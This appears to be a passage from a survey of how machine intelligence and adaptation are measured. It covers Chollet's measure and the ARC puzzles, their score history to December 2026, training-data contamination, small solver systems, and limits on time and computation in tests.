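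*On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) argues that a measure that gives most of its weight to simple tasks can rank simple programs above people, because a very simple program can beat the smartest human on many of those tasks. Any minimum complexity the tester set would be arbitrary, so it is better to increase the complexity step by step and record how far each system gets before it does no better than chance. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later argued that a universal test has to adapt to its subject in this way. Even then, the steps cannot all be small. Insa Cabrera imagines testing donkeys and people in mazes that gain one wall at a time. The test would soon reach the donkeys' level, but people would have to go through many easy mazes before it reached theirs.

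Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also want environments that contain other intelligent agents. In their proposal, agents that collect little reward tend to die and be replaced, and occasionally a new world replaces the old one while the agents stay. The survivors should then be good at dealing with one another and not just suited to a single world. The full version requires far too much computation, so they suggest a practical substitute in which systems that pass one level of the test become part of the environments for the next. There is a little evidence that the presence of other agents affects performance. In a separate trial, Q-learning did worse when Insa Cabrera added agents to the cells, because it had many more situations to keep track of.

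### Why the sum cannot be tested

As recently as 2025, Gamez proposed a single figure for intelligence that sums a system's results over all "umwelts", the environments in which a system can find itself. *On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that nobody can list every combination of environment and task, or measure a system's ability in environments that nobody has tried. Any actual test covers only some of these combinations, and they will differ from the conditions in which people use the system.

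Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. Their weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in any one environment. If a tester could cover environments that held 99% of the total weight, the rest could change the result by at most 1% of that total. In principle, a finite test could therefore come close to the infinite sum. But this works only because complex environments get almost no weight, and complex environments, such as a hospital or a law firm, are the ones people care about.

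### Artificial Open World

Xu and Ren propose generating whole worlds instead of sampling from everything that is possible. Their *Artificial Open World* starts with many simple entities, some positive and some negative, each at a position in space. The generator then creates laws for how they affect one another. For instance, it might produce an equation of motion with random coefficients, or choose the form of the equation at random as well. Groups of entities combine into larger wholes with their own laws, so the world has several levels. The lower-level laws stay fixed while the higher-level ones keep changing, much as the weather changes while particles keep behaving the same way.

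The system under test gets a body made of some of the world's entities. It senses the world at limited resolution and can move its own body. A problem is a pair of states, the present one and a target, and the system has to find actions that lead from the first to the second. Any two states can form a problem, so the supply of problems is practically endless.

Developers may know how the generator works, but they don't see the particular world, with its laws and problems, before a run. Afterwards they can inspect everything, because the next run will take place in a different world with different laws. This removes the dilemma of the hidden test set, which is useful for research only once it is no longer secret. However, the generator's settings must be hard to infer from observations, or a developer could write a program that solves each new world by a standard method.

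The score would combine how quickly the system adapts to a world, how well it does in the end, and how little its performance falls when the laws change. Xu and Ren leave open how to combine these measures and how to allow for problems that would have gone away without any action by the system.

A developer could still train a system on a million generated worlds. Xu and Ren don't see this as a problem, because they want the real world to resemble one that the generator could produce. A system that had learned to cope with all such worlds would then also cope with ours. The proposal depends on that resemblance. Random equations might instead produce worlds that are almost all chaotic or almost all dull, and the 2011 prototype shows how easily that happens. If the worlds have too little in common with ours, skill at adapting to them may be of little use outside the test.

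In 2022 the proposal was a conceptual design. Xu and Ren left the formal description and the software for later, so their paper has no results on whether the generated worlds would be interesting or whether people could learn anything in them.

### A theory of tasks

All of these methods would work better if testers could describe how tasks differ. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) contrasts AI testing with aircraft design. An engineer who increases the wind speed in a simulation knows what the change means physically and can interpret how the aircraft responds. AI researchers usually pick tasks one at a time, without knowing how a board game relates to answering questions or whether success at one should predict success at the other.

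Thórisson and colleagues argue that giving every system the same tasks cannot work as a general way to compare them, because no single test is both usable by all systems and able to tell any two apart. A standard battery would also become obsolete as systems improved, and systems specialized for it would come to take the top scores. The researchers would rather let each system work on tasks that suit it, and use a theory of tasks to relate the results. The theory would have to let evaluators estimate how much time and energy a task needs, break it into parts, compare it with other tasks and generate new variants to specification.

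One example is a vehicle on a frictionless surface. It starts at position 2 and has to pass position 10 within five seconds, using no more than 10 joules of energy. The system sees the position and controls the power. At full power, the fuel runs out after one second and the vehicle coasts the rest of the way, reaching the target 2.863 seconds after the start. At a steady 0.15 joules per second, 8.52 joules are left at the end, but the trip takes 9.865 seconds and misses the deadline. The tester can therefore work out what is achievable before any system attempts the task. Adding friction, wind, hills or a sensor delay would make the task harder by a known amount. Requiring the vehicle to stop at the target would change the goal without changing the physics.

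Thórisson and colleagues suggest measuring difficulty in general by dividing the number of action sequences that solve a task by the number of possible sequences, which gives the chance that a random performer will succeed. If that chance is one in ten for each of two tasks, it is one in a hundred for doing both in a row. This measure doesn't depend on human performance, but it only shows how hard a task is for someone who learns nothing along the way. A combination lock and a puzzle can have the same number of wrong answers, but only the puzzle gives clues, which are what matter in a test of adaptation.

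A theory of tasks could also make novelty measurable. Bieger and colleagues propose to train a system on one task, test it on tasks increasingly distant from that one, and plot its performance against the distance. The more gradually performance fell, the better the system would have generalised beyond its training task. A tester could then report how far from its training task a system can still perform well, instead of only calling a task "new".

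In 2016 this was still an unfinished programme, and Bieger and colleagues describe the measure of distance it needs as "yet-to-be-invented". Current language models raise a further problem. The distance that matters is between the test and everything the system has already encountered, and an outside tester doesn't know everything that a model trained on a large part of the internet has encountered. A task may be far from every other task in the test and still be close to something in the training data.

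### Novelty against comparability

Thórisson and Bieger (2015) complain that most evaluation methods produce a single score that nobody can compare with performance on other tasks. Unfamiliar tasks make this worse because testers have no record of how other people and systems performed on them, so they don't know how hard the tasks are. If a system solves 30% of a set of new problems, it may be poor at adapting, or the problems may be so hard that 30% is a remarkable result.

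| Source of tasks | How the tester can judge difficulty | Comparing systems tested a year apart |
|---|---|---|
| Published fixed set | From many earlier results | Easy to do, but the later system has had longer to prepare |
| Hidden fixed set | From trials with a limited number of people and systems | Fair while the tasks stay secret |
| Templates | From the template's settings, checked against results | Fair on average if both systems get tasks from the same settings |
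| Invented rules | From trials with people who don't know the rules | Possible if both systems meet worlds of similar measured difficulty |
| Open set | Often not at all before the first attempt | Very difficult, because the tasks are different |

Trials with people are the most direct remedy, but they also reveal the tasks to more people, and what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine. Another remedy, used in school examinations, is to repeat a few old questions in each new paper to link one year's marks to the next. But when the test is for AI systems, the repeated questions are the most likely to have leaked. If a later system does better on them, the tester may wrongly conclude that it is more capable and that the rest of the new test is harder than it is.

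A tester can avoid much of this by giving several systems the same new tasks on the same day. That is enough to rank them, which is all Wang asks for. It does not show whether this year's systems adapt better than last year's, unless last year's are still available to be tested on the same tasks.

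## Allowing for prior knowledge: Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

New tasks alone do not make a comparison fair, because two systems can bring very different amounts of relevant knowledge to the same task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) accounts for this by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. François Chollet, then at Google, also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a practical substitute for this measure.

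### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill in two ways. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or they can supply more training data. He illustrates the effect of data with a very simple learner that stores every situation it meets with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action saved with it.

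Suppose this program learns to drive in a racing game. It keeps crashing when it has a thousand stored situations, but drives superbly with ten billion, because nearly every bend then closely resembles a stored one. Its method hasn't changed, though, and if the designers cover the road with ice, the ten billion examples are of little use. The program has gained skill without getting any better at generalising, that is, at coping with situations unlike those it has met.

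Chollet accepts this as a way to build a good driver for that game, but not as progress towards general intelligence. In 2019 he thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, worked much like this kind of lookup, though he acknowledged that later methods might generalise better.

### The measure, term by term

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces for a particular task. For example, a training algorithm might produce a network that plays one video game. The tester lets the system train, freezes the finished program and tests it in new situations. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

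Chollet quantifies this using Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also use to weight environments. He writes it as *H*(*s*), the length of the shortest program that outputs *s*. *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when given *r* as input. If *r* is a long recipe and *s* is the same recipe with one ingredient changed, *H*(*s*) is large but *H*(*s* | *r*) is small. In the formulas below, "solution" means the shortest program that performs well enough in the test.

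**Scope** is the set of tasks on which the tester compares systems. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, but Chollet thinks no system, including people, is intelligent over all possible tasks. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet would therefore restrict the scope to tasks that matter to people.

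**Generalisation difficulty** (*GD*) is the share of the solution that remains to be found, even with the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly:

*GD* = *H*(solution | training solution, initial system) / *H*(solution)

Chollet gives an example in which a program has to label numbers true or false. In training, −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true, so one of the simplest rules is to label positive numbers true and the rest false. This rule fails on the test number, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A program that stores both training examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but it is longer. Generalisation difficulty is zero if the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test, or if the initial system already contains the answer.

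**Priors** (*P*) are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

*P* = (*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)) / *H*(solution)

Only relevant knowledge counts. Adding an encyclopedia of French literature to a chess program would hardly change its priors about chess.

**Experience** (*E*) is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up over all the steps:

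*E* = Σ (*H*(solution | system) − *H*(solution | system, new data)) / *H*(solution)

Each repetition of a lesson adds to a system's experience until the system has absorbed it. If one learner absorbs everything it needs in 10 steps and another takes 100, the last 90 steps count only for the slower one. A slow learner's experience can therefore exceed 1.

Chollet combines these terms and averages over the tasks *T* in the scope:

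Intelligence = average over *T* of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- *ω* is the value that the tester places on reaching that level.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability.

The sum includes only curricula that lead to success, so a system that fails half the time loses half its score on that task. Better teaching raises the score, much as the instructor's help raised the schoolchildren's scores in Büchli and colleagues' experiment.

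### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose that systems C and D both learn a task and always reach the required skill. For simplicity, *ω* × *θ* is 1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, although in the full formula the difficulty depends on the initial system.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Priors plus experience | 0.3 | 1.2 |
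| Difficulty divided by this total | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 |

C and D would do equally well on a test of skill, but Chollet's measure gives C four times D's score. C's total can be less than 1 because C only has to find a program that works well enough, not the shortest solution. If C succeeded only half the time, its score would fall to 1. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would have priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it would score 0 however well it performed.

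The values a tester gives to tasks can change the ranking. Suppose C scores 0.2 on a second task and D scores 0.8. With equal values, C averages 1.1 and D 0.65. If the tester values the second task three times as highly, the averages become (2 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.3 for C and (0.5 + 2.4) / 2 = 1.45 for D. Chollet accepts that these values are subjective and thinks they should reflect what matters to people.

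Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's full formula cannot be calculated for a real system because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest solution to almost any interesting task is also unknown. For a language model, the priors would depend on how much of that solution its billions of weights contain. The formula also leaves out time and computation, so a system that took a year to learn from three examples would score the same as one that took a minute. Chollet suggests that testers could add terms for computation, energy or risk.

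For a practical test, Chollet says testers should compare systems with similar priors, list those priors, use tasks unknown to the developers, and limit practice to an amount a person could manage. The denominator is then roughly the same for every system, so the one that solves more tasks has generalised better.

### How the puzzles stand in for the measure

ARC is short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The original set had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 kept private. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver then applies that rule to a new input and draws the output grid from scratch, after choosing its size. Every cell has to be right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the current rules allow two.

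The grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten colours, but a single-row puzzle is enough to show the idea. This puzzle is modelled on one of Chollet's examples, in which a red object moves. R is red, B is blue, G is green and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Demonstration 2 | B · · R · · | B R · · · · |
| Demonstration 3 | G · R · · B | G · · · R B |
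| Test | B · · · · R R | ? |

The first demonstration fits a rule that red always moves three cells to the right. The second rules this out, because red moves two cells to the left, but red could still be moving towards the nearest object of another colour. The third rules that out too, because red moves to blue although green is nearer. The simplest remaining rule is that red moves towards blue until they touch. The test has two red cells side by side, which no demonstration contained. A solver that treats them as one object will move them together and answer B R R · · · ·.

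Treating neighbouring red cells as one object is an example of what Chollet calls core knowledge. The term comes from developmental psychology, where it refers to a small set of assumptions that people seem to be born with or acquire very early. ARC relies on four kinds:

- objects hold together, persist and affect one another by contact
- some things act in pursuit of goals
- small numbers can be counted, compared and added
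- space has basic properties such as distance, symmetry, and inside and outside

The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of real things. This makes comparing AI systems with people fairer but not perfectly fair, since adults have decades of experience with diagrams, games and puzzles. Chollet lists the choice of priors among ARC's weaknesses, because psychologists don't know exactly what is innate.

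ARC uses core knowledge as the priors in Chollet's formula and the demonstrations as the experience. The percentage of puzzles solved replaces the average over tasks. The score does not include generalisation difficulty, and Chollet admits that he had no measure of it for individual puzzles. Using the score in place of the formula also depends on solvers having roughly the listed priors. If a system has much more relevant knowledge, its percentage again measures skill.

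### Hidden sets and human solvers

In 2025, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a yearly competition on the puzzles, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format. It has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one semi-private and one private (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, which carries some risk of a leak. It keeps the private set for the competition's final scoring, where the systems run offline.

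The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. Two people who tried the private set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved.

The ARC-AGI-2 result shows that people can solve every puzzle without training, but not that a typical person would solve them all. If exactly two out of ten people had solved each puzzle, the average score would have been 20%. A system that scores 90% could therefore score well above the average person and still fail puzzles that some people find easy.

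### Scores from 2019 to December 2026

When Chollet published the puzzles in 2019, he wrote that no existing machine-learning technique appeared able to make headway on them. Progress was slow for several years. By June 2024 the record was 39%, according to ARC Prize, and a month later it passed 40%. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model (a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers).

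| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Best result at the time | 39% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | – | 91.25% |

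The figures for June and November 2026 come from ARC Prize's results table. Ten of the models it lists since June have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%, so that test is clearly saturated. On ARC-AGI-2 the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%, and GPT-6.2 leads the next-best model by 1.6 points, or about two puzzles out of 120. But ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models from stronger ones. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

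ARC Prize announced the results of the 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams scored over 85% on the private set and that Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. This result is particularly informative because the winning systems ran offline on puzzles that commercial models had not received, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the scores. However, Chen and the other teams could still prepare for the general type of puzzle.

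### Methods behind the rise

Chollet had expected success to come from program synthesis, in which a system writes many small programs, keeps those that turn every demonstration input into the right output, and applies the best ones to the test. Several of the methods that raised the scores partly resemble this approach.

The winning entries in both 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training. During the test, the system takes a trained network and trains it further on the demonstrations of the puzzle it has to solve. This is adaptation in a fairly literal sense, but NVARC, the 2025 winner, also relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, which a program generates for practice. Chollet had people make the test's puzzles by hand because he hoped this would prevent anyone from producing unlimited practice material.

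Other systems use what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. They propose a solution, check it against the demonstrations, and use the errors to improve it. Jeremy Berman's system wrote its candidate rules in ordinary language, while Eric Pang's wrote them in Python and built up a library of useful pieces of code. Reasoning models do something similar in their intermediate steps, sometimes at great length. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle using 96 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while its Deep Think version used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

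The startup Poetiq used a harness that adds its own loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Later that month, its harness reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this well above human level. But that score was on the public puzzles, which anyone could have used for training. By the following March, The Decoder considered both versions of the test effectively saturated and attributed much of the progress to harnesses.

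The 2026 competition systems combined many of these ideas. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model worked separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs, and a further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than any single one.

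### Signs of ARC data in training

Models may have done well partly because they had already learned a lot about ARC. ARC Prize (2025) found a sign of this when it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model still mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material.

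That is very likely, since Chollet put 800 of the original puzzles online in 2019, and people have discussed them widely since. It doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden puzzles. ARC Prize suspects a subtler problem, which it calls overfitting on knowledge. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, a model trained on many public puzzles may do well on the hidden ones without having memorised any answers. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether companies had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores.

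Students do learn from practising on past exam papers, and Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models can adapt to puzzles some distance from what they know. But such practice increases the denominator in Chollet's formula, so a score of 95% is a much greater achievement for a system that has never seen an ARC puzzle than for one that has trained on a million, and the leaderboard doesn't distinguish between the two.

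A model that scores lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 has not necessarily overfitted to the older puzzles, because the new ones are harder by design. Beam 1.0, for instance, scored 74% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but systems that cannot have absorbed any ARC data show a similar drop. The clearest example is CompressARC, a tiny network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

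### Small systems

CompressARC is one of several small systems that attempt the puzzles without a language model's vast training data. These systems are a useful comparison because their developers can describe much more precisely the data and prior knowledge built into them.

| System | What it is | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network with 76,000 parameters, trained on one puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
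| Tiny Recursive Model | Network with 7 million parameters and no pretraining | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's model | Small transformer, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Program search without neural networks | – | 13.33% |
| Unnamed 2026 model | Network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | – | 35.69% |

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, comes closest to learning from the demonstrations alone. It starts with random weights and spends about 20 minutes on each puzzle, searching for the shortest description of the grids it can find. A rule that explains all the demonstrations also shortens their description, so compression can lead to the rule. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, instead improves its answer in up to 16 rounds, using a separate internal state as a scratchpad.

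Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It trained for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, using the public training puzzles and the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle may have a new rule, but the rule combines familiar concepts, which is one reason training on the public set helps so much.

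AlexNot uses no neural networks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that searches for short rules by trial, variation and selection. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costs $0.000035. The program scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, above the 24.03% NVARC had scored on the private set in 2025. These two scores are for different sets of puzzles, but they suggest that each system solves some puzzles the other misses.

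These results show that a system can learn some new rules from very few examples without first being trained on a large part of the internet. They also show that a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general intelligence, since a network that can do nothing except ARC puzzles can get 45%. Small systems still have priors that their developers supplied. Case and Danger guide AlexNot's search with detectors for core knowledge, and Vakde's network has a built-in way of representing positions in a grid. Chollet would allow this, since he thinks developers should build core knowledge into their systems.

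The best small systems of 2025 remained far behind the large models, especially on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports a score of 35.69% for a model with 76 million parameters, which suggests that the gap narrowed in 2026. But "trained from scratch" means only that the weights started out random. The network could have trained on a few hundred puzzles or on millions of synthetic ones, and it would be an impressive example of learning from little data only if it had trained on a few hundred. Vakde argues that ARC is not yet saturated as a test of data efficiency if we exclude language models and systems that use large amounts of synthetic data.

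### Wang's objection

Wang agrees with much of Chollet's definition but considers the ARC puzzles "too problem-specific" for his own system, NARS. He objects that the puzzles are entirely about vision and don't encourage hierarchical perception, in which a system builds up from simple features to larger wholes. He thinks Bongard problems, in which the solver has to find the concept that separates two groups of drawings, would be more suitable.

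Language models usually receive ARC's grids as numbers, so the test doesn't require eyesight. But the numbers still encode a picture, and a solver has to recover which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same object. NARS is a reasoning system, so its developers would first have to give it a way to turn grids into statements about objects, and its score would depend heavily on how well they did this. A low score would be weak evidence about its ability to adapt, just as a written exam is a poor measure of intelligence for someone who can't read.

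Wang would prefer tests that don't depend on a particular domain. For instance, a test could require two robots with completely different sensors and limbs to learn the same kind of combined action from the simple actions each one has. Chollet holds that systems are comparable only if they can learn the same tasks, and he set out to measure a human-like form of intelligence. ARC is a reasonable test for systems that handle grids well, but Wang's definition covers all adaptive systems, and ARC can't rank them all.

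### The puzzles and the six requirements

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 were designed to test generalisation, and they meet some requirements for a test of adaptation much better than others.

| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | Partly | Each puzzle has its own rule, but the format and many of the concepts are now familiar |
| Few examples | Within each puzzle | There are about three demonstrations, but developers can train on any number of similar puzzles beforehand |
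| Score reflects improvement | No | The score is the percentage of puzzles solved |
| Limited time and computation | In the competition only | The percentage itself doesn't depend on the resources used |
| Experience carries over | No | Each puzzle is independent of the others |
| Tasks not all fixed in advance | No | Each hidden set is a fixed list |

On Wang's definition, the test's most serious failure is that it is static. The solver can't ask for another example or try something out to see what happens. It has to learn something from the demonstrations, but the tester records only whether the final answer is right. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says the two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", where fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

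Chollet saw this weakness from the start and suggested a dynamic test as a remedy. A program would generate new examples of the same puzzle on request and show the solver whether each answer was right. The score would be the amount of feedback the solver needed before it could answer reliably. Chollet considered this a more direct measure of intelligence as he defines it.

The puzzles are also independent, so if a system learned a useful trick on puzzle 5 and applied it to puzzle 50, as a library like Pang's could allow, the score would not show that experience had helped. Chollet's formula has the same limitation because he assumes, for simplicity, that a system returns to its initial state before each task. He notes that one could extend the formula to learning over a lifetime.

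ARC Prize has dealt with the fixed lists by replacing the whole test when models catch up. It moved from ARC-AGI-1 to the harder ARC-AGI-2, and in March 2026 to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. This brings in new tasks every year or two, but gives developers plenty of time to prepare for each format before it is replaced.

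## Limiting time, memory and computation

Outside the competition, a system that takes a week to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gets the same credit as one that takes a minute. Under AIKR, a system is short of time, memory and computing power. A tester can create this shortage in four ways.

The simplest way to limit a system's resources is to cap them, for example by running every entry on the same computer or letting it store only 10,000 past examples. The tester can also set a deadline, after which answers receive no credit. The environment can keep changing while the system computes, so that a late answer fits a situation that no longer exists. Finally, new tasks can interrupt old ones. A receptionist whose phone rings while a guest is checking in has to decide which task can wait, and then remember where to resume it.

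Developers usually know limits on time, memory and computation in advance, so they can do some of the adapting that would otherwise be left to the system. If a test has 60 tasks and lasts an hour, a developer can write a program that spends at most a minute on each. Preparing a schedule is much harder when the environment changes unpredictably or interruptions come unannounced.

A harness can also hide what a model is able to do by limiting its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness change that let the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and shorten its history when that grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new one.

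Under AIKR, the system should decide for itself whether to keep the model's reasoning. A harness that fixes the amount of memory and lets the system choose what to keep is therefore fairer than one that discards the reasoning.

### Reporting a cost and imposing a limit

Many testers report how much a system spent instead of limiting it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for instance, reports a result of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. By contrast, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, entries on Kaggle, which hosts ARC Prize's competitions, have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

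An invented example shows how much a time limit can matter. On a test of 20 tasks, system E spends 3 minutes on each task and gets 70% right, while system F spends 10 minutes on each and gets 90% right.

| Time allowed | E: expected correct answers | F: expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 | 5.4 |
| 2 hours | 14 | 10.8 |
| 3 hours | 14 | 16.2 |
| No limit | 14 | 18 |

E finishes all its tasks within an hour. F overtakes it only after finishing its sixteenth task, at 160 minutes, so E ranks higher under a two-hour limit and F ranks higher under a three-hour limit.

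If the tester ran both systems without a limit and reported their times, a reader could work out this table only by assuming that F always works at the same pace. Given an hour, F might spend 3 minutes per task and still get 65% right, skip the tasks that looked hardest, or carry on as before and run out of time. The tester would have to impose the limit to find out which. Wang's idea of adaptation includes dividing limited resources among tasks, so reported resource use is more useful to a buyer than to someone who wants to measure adaptation.

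Bieger and colleagues suggest including resources in the performance measure by combining accuracy with speed and energy use. The tester then has to decide how many points an hour counts for. They also suggest measuring how long a system trains before it reaches a set level, such as 0.9 out of 1. This avoids that decision but gives no figure for a system that never reaches the level.

In practice, rankings change with the time allowed. *GameAtlas* (2026) gave 17 models the same 91 game-development tasks, with the same starting files and tools and typically four hours for each task. The models could revise their work after submitting it and getting feedback from hidden tests. On first submissions, Gemini 4 Argon led GPT-6 Astra by 60.25 points to 55.95. By the end, GPT-6 Astra had 69.10 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 63.87, which put it third, behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

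Each model chose when to submit, so this only roughly compares a short deadline with a long one. A model that submitted a rough draft early to get feedback would have looked weak at first, even if it wasn't slow. The later gains also came partly from the feedback, not just from extra time.

### A stream that does not wait

*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which slow learners miss data. Online continual learning means learning from a stream of examples that arrive once and gradually change in character. Earlier tests paused the stream until a method had finished training, however long that took, but in practice data keeps arriving during training. In the paper's example, a program has to check 350,000 tweets a minute for misinformation. If it takes ten minutes to learn from one minute's tweets, more than three million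 more will have arrived by the time it is ready for the next batch.

Their stream consisted of 39 million photographs in the order in which people had taken them, and the task was to name the place, out of 712 possible ones. Each step went as follows:

1. The stream delivers 128 new photographs.
2. The current version of the model guesses where each one was taken.
3. The stream gives the right answers, and the tester scores the guesses.
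4. If the model is free, it starts training on these 128 photographs together with 128 older ones from its memory. If it is still busy with an earlier batch, it never trains on the new ones.

Because the model makes its predictions before it receives the answers, the score reflects how well it keeps up with the stream. A method that needs three times as much computation as the stream allows can train on only one batch in three, and while it trains, the old version of the model continues to make the predictions.

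The researchers compared six published methods with a simple baseline called experience replay, which trains on the new photographs and a random sample of stored ones. They assumed the baseline kept pace exactly with the stream. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses with storage for 10,000 or 40,000 photographs.

| Method | How it works | Computation | 10,000 stored | 40,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
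| Experience replay | Repeats a random sample of old examples | 1 | 18.09 | 20.27 |
| ACE | Treats errors on old and new examples differently | 1 | 17.53 | 19.42 |
| LwF | Also learns from an earlier version of the model | 1.33 | 16.87 | 18.69 |
| RWalk | Discourages abrupt changes to the weights | 2 | 14.60 | 16.07 |
| MIR | Selects which old examples to repeat | 2.5 | 11.37 | 11.89 |
| PoLRS | Trains three copies to adjust the speed of learning | 3 | 12.40 | 13.59 |
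| GSS | Selects a varied set of examples to store | 6 | 8.01 | 9.10 |

The baseline was the most accurate method at every memory size, and methods that needed more computation were almost always less accurate. Extra memory helped every method but did not make up for slowness. With 10,000 stored photographs, experience replay did better than the four methods that needed the most computation did with 40,000.

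The methods that need more computation might have performed worse only because they trained on fewer photographs. To check this, Ghunaim and colleagues made the baseline train longer on each batch and skip as many batches as the method it was compared with. The baseline still outperformed those methods, by up to 3.5 percentage points, so missing data explains only part of the original gap.

The researchers also slowed the stream until each method could train on all of the data. RWalk then beat the ordinary baseline, reversing the result on the fast stream. But the baseline needed only half the available time. When the researchers let it use the rest for extra training, it beat RWalk easily. With the same adjustment, it beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. Giving two systems the same deadline does not necessarily make the comparison fair, because one of them may leave much of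 its time unused.

Ghunaim and colleagues simulated the clock in this experiment by calculating each delay from the number of arithmetic operations, so the results do not depend on the computer used. Real delays also depend on the hardware. For example, PoLRS trains three copies of a model, and someone with three times the hardware could train them in parallel and keep up with the stream. The experiment covered only one task and only networks that learn by changing their weights, so it does not show how well a language model with frozen weights would keep up.

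Language models face a similar problem in games that run in real time. A model that spends twenty seconds working out how to dodge an obstacle may be hit before it moves. *AutoPILOT* (2026) presents a harness for such games and compares it with three others, using the same models in each. One of these, VISTA, makes a single move each time the model calls for one. The other two are the ordinary Codex and Claude Code programs, with tools only for acting and taking screenshots.

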